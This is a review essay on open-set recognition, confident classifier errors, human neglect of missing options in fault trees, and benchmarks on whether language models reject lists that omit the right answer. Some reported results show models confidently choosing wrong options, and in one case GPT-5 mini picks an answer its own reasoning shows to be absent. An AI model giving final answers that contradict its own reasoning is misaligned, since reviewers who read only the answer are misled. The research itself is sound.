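In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task its first formal definition. One of their examples is a classifier that learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a flat boundary between them. Everything on the dog side of the boundary counts as a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training data, so a raccoon on that side becomes a dog too. They call the region far from all known examples open space, and they measure how much of it a classifier claims:

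$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is a list of measurements taken from an image, and $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a ball large enough to hold both the open space and all the training dogs. The ratio is the share of the "dog" region that lies far from any known dog. If that region has a volume of 10 and 8 of it is open space, the risk is 0.8. Adding a second boundary behind the dogs that cuts off 7 of the 8 leaves a region of 3 with 1 of open space, which lowers the risk to 1/3.

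Open-set recognition then means finding the $f$ that minimises $R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets how much they count. Without the second term, a classifier could keep $R_O$ near zero by rejecting almost every input as unknown.

The formula measures volume, not the chance of meeting a raccoon. Scheirer and colleagues justify this by the principle of indifference, since far from the known data there is no reason to expect one label over another. This resembles the assumption that every coin bias is equally likely, but it is harder to defend because volumes change with the choice of measurements. The formula also offers no protection against an unknown animal so similar to a dog that it falls outside the open space.

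### OpenMax

The first method for deep networks was OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed as a replacement for softmax. It works like this:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. The average covers the logits of all classes, because a hammerhead shark should also score fairly high as a great white and very low as a baseball.
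2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their experiments). The fitted curve turns a distance into a probability that an image is an outlier.
3. For a new image, lower the logits of the ten highest-scoring classes according to these outlier probabilities, and add up what they lose to make a logit for "unknown".
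4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 5, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The image lies far from the average of the top class, so OpenMax moves 80% of that class's logit to "unknown". For simplicity, this example leaves the other two logits unchanged. The logits are now 1, 2 and 1, with 4 for "unknown", and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.81. OpenMax thus assigns "unknown" a probability from distance alone, without describing the unknown objects, although Bendale and Boult suggest tuning its settings on a sample of them.

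OpenMax was tested on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 classes, 15,000 of other things, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people find meaningless but the network labels with high confidence. It got 3,450 more images right than softmax with the best possible rejection threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. OpenMax was weak at rejecting unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones. A new species of shark produces much the same logits as a familiar one, so OpenMax will probably accept it.

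Later results for OpenMax were weaker. On photographs of African and Swedish wildlife, *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) found almost no difference between OpenMax and a plain threshold on softmax. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, including Boult and Scheirer themselves, acknowledge that OpenMax did not do much better than a good ordinary classifier.

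### Are better ordinary classifiers enough?

The source cited for that concession is *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), in which Vaze, Han and colleagues asked whether the special methods were needed. They trained networks on some classes of standard image datasets and held back the rest as unknowns. They measured how well a score separates known from unknown images using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50% is chance. Across datasets and methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95.

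They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training and more varied images. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the AUROC of plain softmax confidence rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, above the 79.3% that the best specialised method had reached. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability gave 83.0%. The largest logit still reflects the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards.

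Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers detect unknown classes better because they are better calibrated. This explanation seems incomplete, since calibration on known classes doesn't determine how a classifier responds to images of other classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the largest logit falls because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects anything new. In one of their networks, images of known classes activated about ten features above a set level, and images of new classes about six. They also blurred the objects in photographs to find which features responded to the object and not the background. Those features accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit among unknown objects. If they are right, the classifier will mistake an unknown object for a known class when the object has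 the familiar features.

Benchmark results fit that prediction. When Vaze and colleagues chose unknown classes that closely resembled the known ones, AUROC on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by 5 to 6 points. Raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the confident confusion of new classes with similar known ones the "familiarity trap".

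Vaze and colleagues' evidence from ImageNet is also weaker than it looked. The correlations there were 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones, but Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a later finding that more than 40% of these supposedly unknown images overlap with the known classes. Correctly recognising those images would have lowered a classifier's score.

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. Some detectors measure whether an image's features lie far from the training data, and others measure whether the network is uncertain which known label to give, but neither measurement shows whether the image belongs to a new class. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because classifying the training images had never required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.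 They argue that larger models and more data don't remove the mismatch between what these detectors measure and whether an image's class is new.

The newest results suggest that accuracy on known classes helps a classifier detect unknown ones but isn't enough on its own. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports accuracy of only 55% to 74% on known seizure types in brain recordings, and says the mediocre classifier limited how well any score could detect unknown types. But in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which uses an electronic nose to identify plant diseases, every classifier was at least 98.6% accurate on known classes, and softmax confidence was still far worse than distance-based scores at detecting unknown ones.

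Special methods can also beat a good modern classifier, though usually only slightly. COSTARR, from Rabinowitz and colleagues, uses features that the chosen class normally ignores, because an unknown object may be unusual in exactly those features. With one strong network and a set of unknown images built to avoid overlap, its accuracy on known and unknown images combined was 0.788, compared with 0.744 for softmax confidence and 0.723 for the largest logit. It is harder to know in advance which method will work best. In the wildlife study, the method with the highest AUROC on African animals, 94.2%, scored only 80.6% on Swedish ones, where plain softmax scored 91.2%.

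### Confident mistakes about unfamiliar birds

An average error rate over all unknown images can hide the most harmful mistakes, which are the confident ones. Researchers study these under the name "unknown unknowns". In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to recognise 100 bird species, using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and then showed it photos of 100 other species. The system accepted a photo as known if the highest softmax probability passed a threshold. It wrongly accepted 16.3% of all the unknown birds, and 44.2% of those that got a confidence of at least 0.9.

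The second rate covers only photos of unknown birds, so it is not the chance that a 0.9-confident answer is wrong. The threshold must have been above 0.9, because otherwise every unknown bird with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have passed and the second rate would have been 100%. Both rates therefore count the same wrongly accepted birds, and the second is higher only because it has a smaller denominator. Dividing 0.163 by 0.442 shows that about 37% of the unknown birds got a confidence of at least 0.9, which seems the more worrying number.

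The share of accepted photos that show unknown species depends on how common those species are among all photos. The system accepted about 76% of known birds. If half of all photos show unknown species, about 18% of accepted photos do too. If 1% of all photos show unknown species, about 0.2% of accepted photos do.

Better features didn't make the problem go away. On photos of aircraft, switching from an older network to DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system identified and accepted from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among unknown aircraft with at least 0.9 confidence, wrong acceptances rose from 48.4% to 86.9%. (The two networks are confident about different photos, so this doesn't mean that the same aircraft became harder to reject.)

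Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, separates proposing a class from accepting it. The classifier proposes, say, "nighthawk", and four checks then compare the photo with the nighthawks in the training data:

- whether it is close to known nighthawks;
- whether it is clearly closer to them than to any other species;
- whether most of the training photos nearest to it are nighthawks;
- whether it is closer to the average nighthawk than to the average of any rival species.

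Only the weakest result counts, so doing well on one check can't make up for failing another. EGUR-A combines this result with a measure of how far the photo departs from the general pattern of all the known birds, regardless of the proposed species. It uses only known birds to set the balance between the two and the final threshold.

At its standard setting, EGUR-A rejects 41.1% of known birds and the softmax system rejects 23.8%, so a fair comparison requires adjusting softmax to reject 41.1% as well. Softmax then accepts 26.1% of the unknown birds that receive confident predictions, and EGUR-A accepts 19.8%. Over all unknown birds, though, EGUR-A accepts slightly more, 11.6% against 9.7%. EGUR-A is the better choice only for someone who considers confident mistakes much worse than hesitant ones and can have a person review two in five known birds.

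Which of the two kinds of evidence worked better depended on the images. For birds, the four class checks alone let through 19.6% of the confident unknowns, and the general measure alone let through 33.8%. On a hard set of ImageNet photos, the class checks let through about 51% and the general measure 32.3%. Nobody can be sure which to trust more without seeing some of the unknowns.

### An unfamiliar input and an unproposed answer

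In all these experiments, the classifier fails because the object is new to it. A language model can also leave the answer to an ordinary question out of its options, even when it has learned the answer.

A hypothetical diagnosis system sees two patients. The first has an infection that appeared after the system was trained, with a mix of symptoms and laboratory results unlike anything in its training data. The second has fatigue, weight gain, low mood and a slow pulse, and always feels cold, which is a textbook picture of an underactive thyroid. The system could describe this disease correctly if asked, but it lists depression, anaemia and sleep apnoea, and gives depression a confidence of 0.90.

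A detector of unfamiliar inputs has a fair chance of flagging the first patient. The second patient's notes resemble thousands of others, so nothing in them would trigger the detector, and a better detector would only rate them as ordinary with higher confidence. A detector can also raise false alarms, because notes from another hospital might look unfamiliar if their layout is unusual, even when the right disease is at the top of the list.

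Checking the evidence for the chosen answer can help with both patients. The second patient's slow pulse and constant feeling of cold poorly match confirmed cases of depression, even if nobody has thought of the thyroid. EGUR-A's nearest-neighbour check might work even better here than it does with birds. If many of the most similar past patients had an underactive thyroid, their records include the missing diagnosis, which would not be true of a new infection. Checks that compare the chosen class with its rivals need to draw those rivals from the full set of diseases in the records, because showing that depression fits better than anaemia and sleep apnoea still leaves out thyroid disease.

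Image classifiers offer some support for this. Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejected ImageNet photos from known classes when the network had misclassified them, such as one containing both a lizard and a jeep. COSTARR tends to do the same, because it compares an image with the average of the class the network chose, and a wrong choice lowers the score. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as a limitation that may be useful in practice. Like the second patient, these were ordinary inputs with wrong answers. But the right class was always on the classifier's list, so these results are only indirect evidence about answers that a generator left out.

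The largest logit transfers less well to language models because its nearest equivalent there is the raw probability of an answer's text, which also depends on the wording. Class checks also have a practical problem, since an image classifier comes with labelled examples of every class, but a language model doesn't have them for every answer it might write.

Checking the evidence for the chosen answer also fails when a wrong answer fits as well as the right one. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in image recognition, where an unknown object that resembles a known class can seem to provide enough evidence for that class. If the second patient had reported only fatigue, weight gain and low mood, depression might have passed every check, and only a thyroid blood test would have shown that something was missing.

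## Unknown unknowns: errors that neither model nor reviewer expects

In everyday speech, an unknown unknown is something people don't realise they don't know. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase famous in 2002. Machine-learning researchers use it more narrowly, for a prediction that a model gets wrong with high confidence. If the model's confidence was low, the error is a known unknown.

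*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn to use only colour and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. This error is an unknown unknown, but no option is missing, because "dog" was on the candidate list. Conversely, if a diagnosis system leaves out the right disease and gives each of three wrong ones a probability of about a third, its low confidence gives some warning that it may be wrong.

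The everyday sense of "unknown unknowns" is closer to a missing option. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) applies it to situations, called states, that an agent is unaware of. The agent starts out aware of some states and adds others when its actions lead to them. The paper assumes that, with high probability, the average known state is worth more than any unknown one. That may suit an explorer with a safe base to return to, but not a doctor whose list of diseases is missing the one most worth considering.

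The machine-learning definition also depends on what counts as high confidence. A perfectly calibrated model that makes 1,000 predictions at 0.90 will get about 100 of them wrong. All of these errors are unknown unknowns, even though the model's confidence indicated roughly how many to expect. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the threshold at only 0.65 in their experiments.

### Why checking the doubtful cases doesn't help

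The usual approach in active learning is to have people label the cases a classifier is least sure about. This is a sensible way to find known unknowns, but Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) point out in *Beat the Machine* that it directs people away from confident errors. If the classifier calls the white dog a cat with 0.99 confidence, the photo will be among the last to be labeled.

Random checks find confident errors, but very slowly when the important cases are rare. Attenberg and colleagues consider a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. They estimate that under 0.1% of all pages contain it. Suppose the filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the filter misses one. A reviewer would have to check all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also find about 1,000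 harmless pages that the filter had wrongly flagged.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked for web pages that a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier would misclassify. They earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong.

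The designers revised the game several times. At first, players waited minutes or hours for a human verdict, so the designers had the classifier respond immediately. Players then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The designers therefore split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, and paid larger bonuses when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

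In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted for the hate-speech classifier were errors. When reviewers instead inspected a sample spread evenly across confidence levels, 9% were. For adult content the figures were just over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that players found were offensive pages that the classifier had judged harmless with 100% confidence. (These percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the classifier is wrong, since players picked pages they expected to fool it.)

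The errors that players found seem to have followed patterns, because a new classifier trained on some of them could sort the others fairly accurately. It did poorly on the errors from the reviewers' sample, and a classifier trained on that sample did poorly on the players' errors, so the two searches were finding different mistakes. Still, players can look only for kinds of page they think of, and few people would think to search for hatred of dwarves, one of the rare kinds the paper mentions.

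### Searching group by group

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of cases to check. Their method needs only a classifier's labels and confidence scores, not its internals or training data. It sorts confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence, gives each group a short description, and then selects which group to check next.

The second step is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is a machine. Finding an error earns 1 point, and every check costs up to 0.2. Leaving out a correction for groups that shrink as the search uses them up, the method picks the group with the highest value of

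$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of checks in that group and $N$ is the number of checks overall. Say that after 50 checks, group A has had 20, half of which found errors, and group B has had five, two of which did. At the full cost of 0.2 per check, the average rewards are 0.3 and 0.2. The square root adds 0.63 for A and 1.25 for B, so the search tries B next, because five checks are too few to rule out that B is the better group.

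In a test with cat and dog photos, the classifier was trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The search for unknown unknowns repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely checked white cats. Across four datasets, the search did better than checking predictions at random or checking the least confident ones.

The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features distinguish the clusters. If either assumption fails, finding one error doesn't help to find the next, and the search is no better than a blind one. The first assumption was more likely to hold in the experiments because, in three of the four datasets, the experimenters had created the blind spots by removing particular kinds of example from the training data.

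### Rewarding variety

A search that earns a point for every error has an incentive to keep finding the same one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, show the first five errors that an ideal bandit strategy found in a set of pet photos. Most were of similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. They propose to score a set of discoveries by how much of the data it helps to explain:

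$$U=\sum_x c_x\,\max_{q\in S}\,\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $x$ runs over all the confident predictions, $c_x$ is the confidence of each, $S$ is the set of errors found so far, and the similarity between two cases runs from 1 for identical ones towards 0. ("Coverage" in their title means this reach across the data, not the chance that a list contains the truth.)

As an example, six photos each have a confidence of 0.9 and fall into two groups of three. Photos in the same group have a similarity of 0.8, and photos in different groups have a similarity of 0. The first error found in a group scores 0.9 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 2.34. A second error in the same group adds 0.18, while one in the other group adds 2.34. Both second discoveries would count the same under Lakkaraju and colleagues' scoring.

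Bansal and Weld's search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit method on four datasets, and reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search given the locations of all the errors in advance. The comparison uses the measure that their method was built to maximise, so it mostly shows that the two methods have different goals. More surprisingly, the bandit method also did worse than checking the least confident predictions, and Bansal and Weld's search worked better when it used the classifier's confidence from the start. Confidence therefore carried some information even among predictions above the threshold. Attenberg and colleagues' warning applies best to errors near 100% confidence.

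*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) derives readable rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then asks workers to find cases where a rule fails. If the rule were that reviews containing "great" are positive, a worker might offer "a great way to waste two hours".

### Who knows the right answer?

All these methods need someone who can recognise an error. Attenberg and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute the truth once they knew it, and student interns judged the pages in their experiments. The two search algorithms rely on an "oracle", a source that always gives the true label. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could fill this role, with several people labelling each case to reduce mistakes.

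Researchers now use the term for language models too, and small models adapted to specialised tasks seem especially prone to such errors. The search methods can be applied fairly directly when a language model sorts text into fixed categories. They are much harder to use when the model writes its own list of answers, because the oracle needs to know more. Anyone can see that the white dog is a dog, but to mark "depression" as an error for the patient with an underactive thyroid, a doctor has to think of thyroid disease or find evidence against depression.

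If the doctor does neither and accepts the diagnosis, the search records a correct prediction. A bandit method would then check similar patients less often, even though their lists are the most likely to lack the same disease. The search therefore depends on the reviewer noticing omissions.

### The car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. College students saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. This one showed why a car might not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch, including one called "all other problems". Some saw the full tree, and others saw one of two versions with three branches missing.

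| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | – | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | – |
| Mischief | 0.051 | – | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
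| "All other problems" if everything had moved there | – | 0.468 | 0.611 |

Students who saw the full tree assigned a total of 0.390 to the branches missing from the first short tree. Students who saw that short tree assigned only 0.062 more to "All other problems", or 16% of the missing amount. For the second short tree, the figure was 28%. In both cases, students assigned the rest to the causes still listed.

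The first group's answers closely resemble the output of softmax with options missing. If we delete the three branches from the full-tree estimates and rescale the rest to total one, we get 0.43 for the battery, 0.32 for fuel, 0.12 for the engine and 0.13 for "all other problems". The students' averages were 0.43, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.14. The match is looser for the second group, which gave "all other problems" 0.23, compared with 0.17 from rescaling.

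Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, made the same kind of error. The probability they gave to "all other problems" rose from 0.060 to 0.215, but it should have reached 0.441. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to that category, against 16% for students with the same short tree. However, the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

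A follow-up study found the same pattern, and people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012) adds that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general account of such results. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

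$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

where $s$ is support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. This has the same form as softmax, with support in place of the exponentiated scores. Naming the parts of a hypothesis, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support.

Suppose a flat battery and "something else" each have a support of 4, so the battery's judged probability is 0.50. If we replace "something else" with the starter, the fuel system, the ignition and any other cause, with supports of 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the alternatives total 7. The battery's judged probability falls to 4/11, or 0.36, although nobody has learned anything new about the car. Brenner and Koehler later developed a model of how each part contributes to the support for the whole.

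Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for two complementary hypotheses add up to one, but their estimates for the separate parts of a hypothesis tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than frequencies. Since the fault-tree task asked about frequencies, a reviewer who thinks in probabilities may be even more sensitive than its participants to how a list is written.

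Professionals also show the effect, including experienced lawyers who forecast trial outcomes and people who plan searches for missing persons. The search planners think it more likely that someone has left the search area if they first consider specific ways the person could have left.

### Other explanations

*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree. Availability means that missing causes don't come to mind, as in support theory. Ambiguity means that people are unsure where one branch ends and another begins, so they might count a bad ignition cable as a battery problem. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the causes that matter.

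The original instructions give some reason to take the credibility explanation seriously. According to the instructions, the tree showed "major deficiencies" and probably didn't cover all possibilities, so students could reasonably conclude that the missing causes were minor. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because moving causes between branches wouldn't make the car seem less likely to fail.

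Unpacking can also reduce belief. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, even though it can't be. People seemed to average the two likelihoods. If A seems 60% likely and B 10%, the average is 35%, so adding B makes the combination seem less likely than A alone. In later experiments on causes of death, "a natural cause" similarly seemed more likely on its own than when the description listed unlikely examples. A catch-all illustrated with far-fetched diseases could therefore seem less likely than one with no examples.

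### Reading a tidy list

None of these experiments used lists written by a language model, but such lists have the features that caused trouble. A model typically describes each option in a few sentences and mentions the evidence for it, but gives "other causes" one line at most. For the thyroid patient, the list would connect fatigue and low mood to depression, but the slow pulse and constant feeling of cold would count for little until somebody named the disease they point to.

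Adding a "none of the above" line is unlikely to be enough, since the fault trees already had one. A longer list isn't necessarily safer either. If a model lists major depression, seasonal depression and burnout separately, support theory predicts that mood problems as a group will seem more likely, even though the list still omits thyroid disease.

Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks. The model divides all the probability among the options it wrote, and a reviewer who reads them first may do much the same. Writing down alternatives before opening the list could help, but a resulting feeling that something is missing doesn't reliably show how likely it is that the list is incomplete, because naming alternatives can raise belief in them whether or not they are true. A record of how often the system's past lists contained the right answer is better evidence, provided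 that someone determined the right answer without relying on the lists.

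## Can language models tell that no listed answer is right?

People who saw a fault tree with missing branches moved most of those branches' probability to the causes still listed. Researchers test language models for a similar weakness by removing the correct answer from a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model rejects the remaining options. The list's coverage is then zero, so any option the model picks is wrong, however confident the model is.

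### "None of the above" as the right answer

The simplest test replaces the correct answer with "none of the above." Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, did this with questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and tested 28 models. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. (The fall from 63.2% to 28.5% in the paper's conclusion is for one small model, Llama 3 8B.) When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, average accuracy was 67.4%, so the phrase alone did not cause most of the drop. In an exam study the paper cites, students' average scores also fell, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was correct.

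In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also replaced the correct answers to medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this option was now correct for 68 of the questions. Accuracy fell for all six models tested. It fell by 9 and 16 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length, and by 26 to 38 points for the other four. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop, from 81% to 43%.

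Bedi and colleagues treat such losses as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That doesn't quite follow, because a model could reason well about which treatment is best and still assume that one of the listed ones is right. A low score can also mean either that the model didn't react to the missing answer or that it never knew the answer.

### Questions the models had already solved

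Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, separated these two causes. They started with 1,237 mathematics questions with ten options each and dropped 119 because the official answer looked wrong or a second option might also be right, leaving 1,118. One dropped question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and listed both 1:04 and 15:60.

Each model answered the original questions three times. Kim and Jung then deleted the correct option and had the model answer three more times, either by choosing one of the nine remaining options or by replying ABSTAIN. In the prompt, they offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the model to abstain if no choice was correct. Their main analysis covers only the questions a model had answered correctly in all three original runs.

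GPT-5 still chose an invalid option 10.2% of the time on the 1,080 questions it had solved this reliably, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time on its 1,051. Rates for the other seven models ranged from 8.6% for Qwen3-8B, which gave a usable reply only 77% of the time, to 45.5% for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and Sonnet 5 at medium, so both might do better at higher settings.

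In two replies, GPT-5 mini worked out the right answer but chose a wrong option when the right one was not listed. One question asked for the sum of an infinite series. The model correctly worked out 1.58198 and chose 1.581 when that was listed. Without that option, it worked out 1.58198 again and chose 1.618 as the closest. Another question asked, in effect, how many people a group needs to guarantee that it contains either three who all know each other or two who are strangers. GPT-5 mini worked out that the answer was 3, noted that 3 was not listed, and chose 6, the answer to a better-known version of the problem. In both cases the written reasoning showed that the right answer was missing, but a program that reads only the final letter would not detect this.

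Kim and Jung also varied the penalty, using six of the smaller models. Under a penalty of 1, choosing an option with probability $p$ of being right earns $4p-(1-p)$ points on average, which beats abstaining only when $p$ is above 1/5. The threshold is 1/9 for a penalty of 0.5 and 1/3 for a penalty of 2. A model that took the penalty into account might abstain more as it grew, but no model's rate of invalid choices changed by more than 1.5 points. If a model estimated that the examiner probably meant 1.618, though, choosing it would be sensible under all three penalties. They are mild, so the experiment doesn't show what a severe penalty would do.

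The wording of the instruction mattered much more. The table shows how often each model chose an invalid option on questions it had reliably solved.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
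| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Telling models to abstain if unsure helped little and made three of them slightly or clearly worse, perhaps because a model that has just solved the problem isn't unsure. Telling them that every choice might be wrong reduced invalid choices by 33% to 71%.

Mathematics is probably a favourable subject for this test. A model that has calculated a number can look for it on the list, which gives it a kind of independent check. Tam and colleagues also found that mathematics scores fell less than those in most other subjects. On 340 questions from a mix of subjects, GPT-5 mini chose an invalid option 42.2% of the time, against 12.8% in mathematics, again counting only questions it had reliably solved. (The mixed questions had three options left instead of nine, so subject may not explain the whole difference.)

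### Abstaining when the answer is there

A model that always chose "none of the above" would get a perfect score on lists without a right answer, so researchers also need to measure how often a model chooses that option when the right answer is listed. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that read images, found that models sometimes chose "none of the above" when a listed answer was right, and that their performance collapsed when no listed answer was right.

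Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, used two versions of 194 questions about findings from Arctic research, all with an option to abstain. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong option. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the first version and 74.1% of the second, and Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on 36.1% and 46.9%. The increase was statistically significant only for these two models, and the average across eight models was only 5 percentage points.

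Astra was much worse at avoiding wrong options when the right answer was missing. It then chose a wrong option 26% of the time. Its overall accuracy implies that, with the right answer present, it chose correctly about 34% of the time and wrongly only about 3%. Its 74.1% alone makes it look cautious because that figure doesn't show this difference. Language models wrote and checked the study's questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some supposedly wrong options may be right.

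The way a test lets models abstain also affects the result. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models groups of five questions about a long passage and removed the right answers to two of them. When "none of these" was a printed option, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 24% of the questions that had no right option. This rose to 30% when only the instructions allowed it to say "none", and to 70% when the options for all five questions were also combined into one long list. But the printed option also led the model to decline 16% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with 5% for the long list.

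Both error rates matter to someone deciding what to make of a "none". Suppose 40% of lists lack the right answer, as in the earlier diagnosis example. With a printed "none of these", Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 89.7% of passage questions without a right option and 18.0% of those with one. The probability that the answer is missing after it declines is then

$$\frac{0.40\times0.897}{0.40\times0.897+0.60\times0.180}\approx0.77$$

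If Gemini chooses an option instead, the probability that no listed answer is right falls to 0.08. The same calculation with Fable 5.1's rates on the Arctic questions gives 0.46 after it abstains and 0.36 after it chooses, so its response barely changes the initial 0.40. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because Gemini was given the passage while Fable had to rely on what it had learned. But it suggests that abstention is far more informative when a model can check the options against evidence.

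### Decision models

Some products, called decision models or System One models, are designed only to score a supplied list. They return a choice and its probabilities instead of text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) quotes the developer of Jev, the model from the rheumatology exam, as saying they are for "fast, structured decisions that software can use directly". Jev was well calibrated on that exam, and *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found a calibration error of only 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets.

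In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on lists with no correct choice. The tasks were to choose the software tool that a request needs, the passages that support the answer to a question, or the articles of a human rights convention violated in a court case. Without a "none of the above" option, the models gave their top choice an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and task.

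The contrast is clearest in the legal task. On cases with exactly one violated article, all three models had a calibration error between 1 and 3 percentage points. On cases with no violation, their average confidence was 0.83 to 0.87, and every choice was wrong. A company that tested calibration only on cases with one violation would not detect this overconfidence.

Luna Decisions can also refuse a request and return no probabilities. It refused 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random choices, so its average confidence covers only the lists it answered. Munot repeated one refused request with small changes, and the model answered when the list included either a passage that fitted the question or a "none of the above" option. A refusal may therefore be a useful sign that nothing on the list fits, but the model gives no reason for refusing, and one request is weak evidence.

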